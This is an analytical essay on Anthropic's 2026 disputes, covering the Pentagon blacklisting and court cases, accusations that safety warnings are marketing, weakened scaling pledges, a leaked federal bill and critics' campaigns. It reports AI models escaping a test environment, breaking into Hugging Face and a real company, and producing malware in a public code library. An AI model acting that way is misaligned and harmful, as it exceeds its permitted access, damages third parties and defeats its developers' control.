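Amodei apologised for the memo's tone the day after it leaked, but did not withdraw his argument about OpenAI's safeguards. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said that Anthropic had not leaked the memo, that he had written it on a difficult day, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

People involved in the discussions told Semafor that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo appeared. Amodei said on 5 March that recent talks had been productive, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with him, then announced that there were no active negotiations. Hegseth had made his formal determination the day before the memo leaked, so the memo did not cause the designation. At most, it spoiled a chance of a quick reversal. Such a chance may have existed,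 since the court found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract just after blacklisting Anthropic and had told the company "we are very close here".

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that the memo also offended Anthropic's supporters, because many of the employees Amodei had insulted had signed letters backing him. On 13 March, nine days after the leak, employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief in support of Anthropic's legal challenge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI's leaders also continued to oppose the designation. They had a practical reason to, since a government that could blacklist one American AI company over its contract terms could do the same to another.

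### The designation in court

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her ruling struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

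The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court was likely to agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

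The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and, by September, was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The State Department had begun switching to OpenAI in March. Anthropic estimates that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It made this estimate while suing the government, but the loss was clearly much larger than the original $200 million agreement.

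OpenAI's position improved at the end of August, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's talks had begun over this portal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School had argued in March that the companies could have "stood together against the Pentagon" but had let the administration play them off against one another. OpenAI said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to settle with Anthropic. That is some defence against the charge that it exploited a competitor's trouble, although OpenAI still took the work.

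### Surveillance and catastrophic risk

The dispute was about how a customer may use AI, not about a safety commitment on catastrophic risk. Surveillance was much easier to campaign on than such a commitment. Critics could read the disputed clause, point to what it left out and see within days whether OpenAI had added it. People didn't need technical knowledge to dislike the government buying their location records. By contrast, outsiders rarely see the tests that are supposed to trigger a delay, and few customers know that a company has promised one. Anthropic softened the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy that same month, and Claude still went to the top of Apple's app chart.

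Amodei's argument against OpenAI's safeguards also applies more to some kinds of misuse than to others. A filter can often detect a request for help with a nerve agent from its wording, but it cannot determine from a list of locations who bought the data. Filters may therefore work better against some catastrophic misuse than against surveillance, although users can disguise dangerous requests too.

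Employee pressure is the part of this episode most likely to carry over to decisions about holding back a model, because AI researchers care about catastrophic risk and understand the details. But OpenAI's staff won a change that let the company keep its contract, and the company would lose far more by postponing an important model. Anthropic's refusal is closer to a sacrifice of that kind. It probably made a competitor's contract stricter, but the Pentagon still obtained AI from other companies. If one company alone held back a dangerous model, a competitor might likewise release one.

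## The charge that safety warnings are marketing

In April 2026, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for its new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic had described Mythos as exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and at first let only selected organisations use it so that they could repair their systems. Altman granted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but he thought fear was also a convenient argument for a company that wanted to keep powerful AI under its own control.

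Such accusations could harm the wider effort to reduce AI risk, because people who learn to hear warnings as sales talk may ignore a true one, whoever gives it. Altman soon faced the same suspicion himself. By September he and Amodei were saying that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed independent testing before release. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggested that the two companies wanted to influence the coming rules and to raise money when they sold shares to the public.

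### What the models did in July

Events that summer made Anthropic's claims about hacking more believable. On 16 July Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had exploited weaknesses in its website with no human involved. Five days later OpenAI said that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face while carrying out a task. Anthropic then reported that one of its models had attacked a real company, mistaking it for a fictional one in a test. Another model, which Anthropic later identified as Claude Mythos 5, had produced malicious software that ended up in a public library of downloadable code.

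*Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) treats these disclosures as part of a publicity campaign. The article cites a New York Post investigation in which industry insiders claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had oversold the incidents to win rules that would keep out future competitors. Abhi Kumar, a co-founder of Voice AI, thought the events looked more like a failure to secure a test environment than a machine "waking up".

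Kumar may well be right about the security, but a model that gets the chance to reach somebody else's systems through a badly secured test must still be able to break into them. Hugging Face, the victim, made the first announcement, which also fits badly with the theory of a planned campaign. These incidents involved other models, so they don't measure how good Mythos was in April, but they do show that within months of Altman's remark, models from his company and from Anthropic could break into real systems.

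### Startups, advertisements and open models

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made the charge before Altman. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture at the expense of startups. Amodei (2025) responded a few days later, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from SB 53. He also argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Anthropic preferred a single national standard, but Amodei thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

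The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, since a law can hardly crush startups it doesn't cover. But the law does cover Anthropic's largest competitors. Anthropic had published a safety framework two years before the law passed, so it had less to do to comply than a company like xAI, which had finished its first framework only that August.

Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements of February 2026 gave its critics a clearer example of marketing. In each of the four commercials, a person asked an actor playing a chatbot for personal advice and got a product pitch instead. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Goldman reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted on television that the campaign wasn't about OpenAI or "any other company other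 than us", a claim that is hard to believe.

In his reply to the commercials, Altman also called Anthropic "authoritarian". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Altman raised the issue of control again two months later, when he criticised the launch of Mythos. By then Anthropic had spent millions of dollars to make people distrust a competitor's product, which made it easier for OpenAI to present Anthropic's next warning as another advertisement.

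The dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 concerned rules that could have kept competitors out. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without asking its developer. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just come close to the best American models at a lower cost. Partly in response, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for a letter urging policymakers not to restrict such models. Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed, and Google and OpenAI joined them the following weekend, but Anthropic declined. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, suggested that Anthropic was using safety to shield its closed models from competition, Quartz reported.

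Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He conceded that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal. He wanted tighter controls on the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments and a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He also wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

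These policies would probably help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests would be a bigger obstacle for open models than for closed ones, because regulators would have reason to be stricter with models that developers can't withdraw or add safeguards to once people have downloaded them. But this is also the main safety argument for testing open models. Amodei's example was biology, where attackers may have a built-in advantage, so giving both sides the same model could help attackers more than defenders.

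The companies that signed the letter also had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* pointed out that OpenAI backed investment in open AI while selling closed models. Almost everyone in the dispute stood to profit from the policy they recommended, so we can't judge how dangerous open weights are from their interests.

### A profitable warning can still be true

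Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to answer the charge in October. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of it:

- **Hype.** Companies call their product dangerous to make it sound powerful.
- **Distraction.** They talk about human extinction so that people talk less about the harm AI already does.
- **Regulatory capture.** They want the government to conclude that only a few large companies can be trusted with AI.

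Alexander considers all three "clearly false". His main evidence is that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings, and that company leaders gave them before they had companies.

He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also lists people who gave up money or position to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

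Amodei was discussing the risks of superintelligence by October 2013, when he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired as an adviser Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

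This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies, because the survey doesn't compare the two groups. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent still thinks it unlikely. And Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, says he isn't worried, though he has a commercial interest too, because he runs an AI company valued at $3 billion.

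A better objection to Alexander is that sincere people can still benefit from what they say. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, had made this argument six days earlier in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off the September debate, had written that his former colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, "intentional or not". If so, Amodei's words from 2013 prove that he meant them, but they could still help sales in 2026. Commercial interest could also affect which of his sincere beliefs the company publicises, and when.

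But Serazio's argument is about how a warning benefits a company, and he accepts that the risks can be real. A locksmith profits from warning people about burglars, which is a reason to check the number of burglaries but doesn't show that the town is safe. The July break-ins are comparable evidence about hacking. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so people have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement, and doubts about motive matter more.

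### Does fear sell AI?

Safety warnings could work as hype because investors, who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, need to believe that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Serazio jokes that if AI can destroy civilisation, it can surely deal with your email. He notes that Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, before most of that money arrived. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but this doesn't show that they attracted the money, since AI models also became much more useful over the same period.

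Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't expect fear to work on ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials showed AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. If fear were the best way to sell chatbots, we would expect some of it in the commercials.

Alexander also argues that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and public opinion gives him some support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 30 per cent of American adults thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A marketing campaign has failed if it leaves most of the public wanting less of the product. But businesses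 and investors may react differently, and they matter more to Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses.

Hype is a more plausible explanation for the launch of Mythos than for warnings about extinction. A model that finds security flaws is valuable to anyone with software to protect, so describing the danger could also attract customers. But restricting access meant giving up sales, at least for a time, and if the company had exaggerated the model's ability, it would soon have disappointed the organisations using it. The launch could therefore have been both good publicity and a reasonable precaution.

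### Does extinction distract from present harm?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were once again talking about existential risk while neglecting present dangers such as military AI, which is already used to kill people. She thought existential risk was a more comfortable subject for the companies than surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or their models' hacking incidents. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues more broadly that the press's obsession with doomsday diverts attention from the fact that America's public-interest regulators no longer function.

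Shoker and the insiders whom the New York Post quoted can't both be right about the hacking incidents. She says the companies would rather avoid the subject, while the insiders say the companies exaggerated it for publicity. The companies did publish the incidents, which counts against Shoker on this point, although Hugging Face had made one of them public before OpenAI spoke.

For distraction to work, people would have to care less about present harm when they hear about extinction. Americans were still concerned about other AI problems after a month of headlines about extinction. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.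 About as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers, and most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves.

These polls measure what people worry about, but Shoker's complaint is partly about what journalists and politicians spend their time on. Their time is limited, so she could be right that military AI got less of their attention that month. Even if it did, the companies need not have planned it, since newspapers have their own reasons to print stories about the end of the world.

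### Who would the rules protect?

The regulatory capture version of the charge is the hardest to dismiss, because companies in many industries have used regulation against competitors and Amodei admits that some rules would protect his company. Hussain argues that once the largest companies define safety, compliance costs rise fastest for smaller rivals, open-source projects and foreign companies.

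The exemptions in SB 53 and in Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests suggest that startups, at least, are not the main target. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, so the demand predates its plan to sell shares. Capture also doesn't explain why independent researchers and former employees want regulation, since they own no company that regulation would protect.

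These objections do not rebut a milder version of the charge. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A law can exempt every startup and still demand little more than the largest companies already do. SB 53, for example, lets developers choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's proposal in November that companies agree on limits to AI's abilities raises the same question of who chooses the measure. The public should therefore look closely at the rules that companies recommend, even if it accepts their account of the danger.

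The accusers also have financial or political interests. Huang dismissed "doomsday narratives" in a television interview, and both he and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies should move as fast as possible and slow down only if they felt unsafe. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips when every company moves fast. President Trump, who has built his policy around beating China, called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. If such interests were enough to refute a warning, they would also refute these reassurances.

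### What the public believes

In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, 26 per cent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Sixty-three per cent saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Only 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

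That conclusion overstates the leaders' influence. People who fear AI may have got the idea from films, from Hinton or from using the technology. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 per cent had none. Because the first two figures add up to 147 per cent, at least 47 per cent of Americans were worried about the danger and also distrusted the leaders.

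Opinion about Musk followed a similar pattern. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) showed people a quotation in which he called AI an existential risk and asked them to respond in their own words. His warning resonated with many, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. The survey ran from 23 March to 3 April, before Altman's remark about Mythos.

Many Americans thus seem able to distrust a company leader without dismissing the danger. Their distrust may help people who want stricter laws, because someone who trusted the companies completely would have less reason to want outsiders to check their work. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Distrust is a bigger problem for voluntary promises, which depend on people believing that a company will keep them.

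### Concern rose anyway

Concern about extinction has risen among some Americans, though we might expect it to have fallen if the marketing charge had persuaded most people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity grew from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost the same, at 45 and then 44 per cent.

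Other polls that autumn also found widespread concern, but differences in wording make it hard to say how fast it grew. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Politico's figure in September was more than twice as high, but its question used a lower threshold, since a "moderate" chance need not mean likely. The belief had little political weight in June, when only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

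The summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came shortly before the September polls and probably drew attention to the risk. Concern might have risen further if nobody had called the warnings marketing. It did not rise among conservatives, which would fit that explanation, because Trump and Sacks were among those making the accusation. But conservatives may have followed Trump's opposition to slowing down AI, whatever they thought of the companies' motives. Many were still worried, with 60 per cent of Trump voters in the Politico poll seeing at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters.

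None of these polls isolates the effect of AI companies attacking one another. The idea of a reputation commons predicts that Altman's remark would damage trust in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but a survey can't show this if its respondents have also heard about rogue models, job losses and Trump's views on AI. Researchers could test it with an experiment in which one group reads Anthropic's warning about Mythos, a second reads the warning with Altman's reply, and a third reads the warning with the same reply attributed to an independent academic. All three groups would then rate how dangerous they think such models are and how much they trust each company. If Altman's reply reduced trust in Anthropic but didn't change people's view of the danger, the harm would fall mostly on the companies. If it also made people think the models were safer, companies would be weakening public support for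 precautions whenever they called a competitor's warning marketing.

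## The campaign against Anthropic's safety reputation, 2026

Anthropic built its name on taking catastrophic risk more seriously than its competitors, but in 2026 many people who shared its worries turned against it. They first objected when it withdrew a promise in February. Their criticism peaked on 18 November, when about ninety prominent people signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, but it had been moving towards a delay since September, and there is no good evidence that the statement caused it.

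### The promise to pause

The RSP of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. The promise did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

The February 2026 version dropped this unilateral promise. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Under the old rule, an outsider could at least ask whether a particular safeguard existed, whereas the new rule depends on what Anthropic's leaders think. It doesn't require a delay if they believe a competitor is ahead. If they believe Anthropic is ahead, they have a strong commercial reason to conclude that the risk is not yet significant.

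Anthropic argued that one company could not keep such a pledge while its rivals accepted no similar limits, and in October Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. This argument has some merit. If Anthropic had paused alone, dangerous models might have arrived only a little later, from companies it considers less careful. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a company least wants to stop.

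Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thought the original policy had never offered much protection. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argued that Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors, and that it was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Most later critics disagreed with her about the old promise and were angry because they thought it had been worth keeping.

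Anthropic made the change openly. It calls the RSP a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2023) and posts recent versions beside marked-up comparisons showing the changes. Three more versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Critics can follow the edits, but they can't rely on any version staying in force for long.

### Resigning in protest

*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on X on 9 September that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model.

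The post had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. That probably overstates Coxon's influence, because the same article says the post "reignited" a bipartisan push, so the push already existed. But few people had heard of Coxon before, and in a week he had drawn more attention to existential risk than most campaigns do in years.

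That month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. He stayed at the company. He and Coxon both took the risk of extinction seriously, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He did not single out Anthropic, but his advice threatened it more than most companies, because Amodei's strategy depends on attracting people who care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always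 take more interest in the practice. If careful researchers refused to join Anthropic, or left and explained why, the same pressure would work against it.

Leaving can also make a company less safe. Staff objections helped to tighten OpenAI's Pentagon contract in March. When the most worried employees leave, fewer people remain to object to the company's next mistake, and their replacements may worry less. Bengio's advice is therefore most likely to work if many people leave together, especially people whose skills are scarce. Safety researchers may not be the people a company most needs to train its next model, but Coxon's former colleagues in pre-training would be much harder to do without.

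### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly given congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage.
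- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on what they found.
- Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
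- The federal law would override some state laws on AI.

California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the disasters that a developer must assess and report on. Anthropic's draft used them to set the minimum danger at which the government could act, and the danger also had to be "imminent". A model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in two years' time could arguably have stayed on sale.

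*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". They said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. But on this point the draft went further than SB 53, the state law it resembled, which gives California no power to block a model. The advocates' stronger objection was that the draft might have taken away states' right to pass anything stricter.

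Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had been advocating these ideas for months and that policymakers had wanted to see them written as a bill. He said the text did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators treat a draft as its sponsor's request and negotiate down from it. He concluded that Anthropic was "roughly fine" with a compromise he would reject. He also thought passing the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

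By 20 October Anthropic had said that it would rewrite part of the bill. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a long post from early December in which Amodei took responsibility for two faults: his team had made the text look like a complete bill, and the clause overriding state law was too broad. He said that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

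This complaint had the clearest result of anything Anthropic's critics attempted that autumn. They named a specific fault, the company promised a revision within four days, and its chief executive later agreed with part of the complaint. Anthropic also gave up very little by conceding, since the draft had no legal force and, if Amodei is right, nobody was trying hard to pass it.

### Calvin's nine criticisms

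Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, was now chief strategy officer at Encode. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic's reply about the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and he listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered in a post on 21 October, with several of his answers covering more than one item. More than 800,000 people had viewed the post by the time Constantin (2026) published *I take responsibility*.

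| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips. | Ordinary business that began before his September call for a slowdown |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power. | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. | The same |
| Anthropic spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research. | The same |
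| It dropped its unilateral promise to slow down or stop. | Necessary for flexibility |
| It wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to go with its RSP. | Necessary for flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. | Could have been handled better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". | Could have been handled better |
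| It gave Congress the draft bill. | Could have been handled better |

The first four criticisms don't accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, because it never undertook to buy fewer chips. Any large AI company needs computing power, so "ordinary business" is a fair answer to the first two. It is a poor answer to the next two because using Claude to develop AI is an early form of recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic itself describes as a possible threat to humanity. Amodei's point about dates shows that he did not call for a slowdown and then start speeding up, but it doesn't explain why the work should continue at the same pace. Six weeks later he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he evidently agreed that this work needs some restraint.

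The compliance framework is the most technical item and possibly the most underrated. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose. According to Calvin, it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work before or without selling it. If he is right, California could not fine Anthropic under that framework for using a dangerous model internally, whatever the voluntary RSP said. Calvin complained that Anthropic had gained too much flexibility.

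Amodei had little choice but to concede the next two. Anthropic had already retreated from its letter to Congress, and in its own assessment of the hacking incidents in September it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei contradicted the remark about safety from second place, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The remark would justify almost any acceleration, because if nobody can do safety from second place, staying in first place becomes a safety measure.

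### Amodei's nine sacrifices

Amodei also offered a list of his own, of things Anthropic had done in the past year that made AI safer and cost it money. He thought that they far outweighed Calvin's. In brief, Anthropic had:

1. supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version
2. put strict biological safeguards on its models
3. held back Claude Mythos
4. published an essay calling for regulation
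5. refused the Pentagon's terms
6. supported controls on chip exports
7. turned away companies under Chinese control
8. published long reports on its models' risks
9. given a 5 per cent stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

The Pentagon dispute is the best example, since it cost Anthropic billions of dollars by its own estimate. Another good example is the delayed release of Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the four-month delay was a large part of any lead it had.

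The biological safeguards also seem to have been worthwhile, although Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are and that competitors use this to win customers. In September, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of such weapons.

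Other items are less convincing as sacrifices. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and publishing an essay requires little sacrifice. The stock contribution is expensive, but its value for safety depends on what the fund does with the money.

A larger difficulty is that most of Amodei's items concern who may use a finished model and how, whereas Calvin was mainly worried about how fast Anthropic builds the next one and what could make it stop. Holding Mythos back from customers for four months did not by itself prevent Anthropic from using it to develop a successor. A company can therefore give up a great deal of revenue for safety while still rushing to build the systems it fears most.

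Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Calvin's comments constructive and honest, and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. Mowshowitz found it "amazingly great" that Amodei had replied at length and with substance. Anthropic restored none of the promises on Calvin's list as a result, but readers learned which of them Amodei was prepared to defend.

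### "Not a safe AI company"

The next attack was much less specific. On 18 November Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It is three sentences long and makes these claims:

- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first".
- It uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
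- It has "lobbied for self-serving regulation".
- It is not a safe AI company, and people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

The first claim is accurate as a description, since Anthropic both warns about such systems and works towards them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre also said Anthropic was presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he admits "a real tension" between leading the field and not speeding it up. Whether people see that tension as a necessary drawback or as hypocrisy will depend on whether they think the strategy works.

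The claim about pledges is right except for the word "quietly", which is unfair. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in public, and the press covered it widely.

The centre's most disputable claim is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. In his December post, Amodei confirmed that he had drafted alternative structures for SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Those amendments reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred, which supports the accusation. Amodei's defence is that every large AI company hated the bill and Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one of them became neutral.

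Anthropic's later record is better. In a post replying to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, Amodei said that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key part in passing one in Illinois. He said it had also helped to fund opposition to Leading the Future, which campaigns against AI regulation. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were always good at saying sensible things about safety laws, but that people now had to judge them by their actions.

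Other readers of the post made the opposite objection. Alexey Fateev, an X user, asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws at all. Both kinds of critic can use the phrase "self-serving regulation". A safety researcher can take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules too weak to restrain it, while a supporter of open-weight models can take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules strict enough to crush its competitors. The phrase let people who wanted opposite policies sign the same statement, but it also prevented the statement from recommending a policy.

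### An unusual coalition

The signatories certainly had little else in common. They included:

- the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl
- three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics
- Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and several leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development
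- Gary Marcus and Émile Torres, who are known for criticising both AI companies and parts of the AI safety movement
- Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement, which wants people to build AI as fast as possible.

Hendrycks said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything", but that all of them recognised the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Their disagreements make the coalition harder to dismiss as one faction quarrelling with another. Steven Pinker, for example, has long been sceptical of AI doomsday predictions, so few people could accuse him of signing out of loyalty to those who make them.

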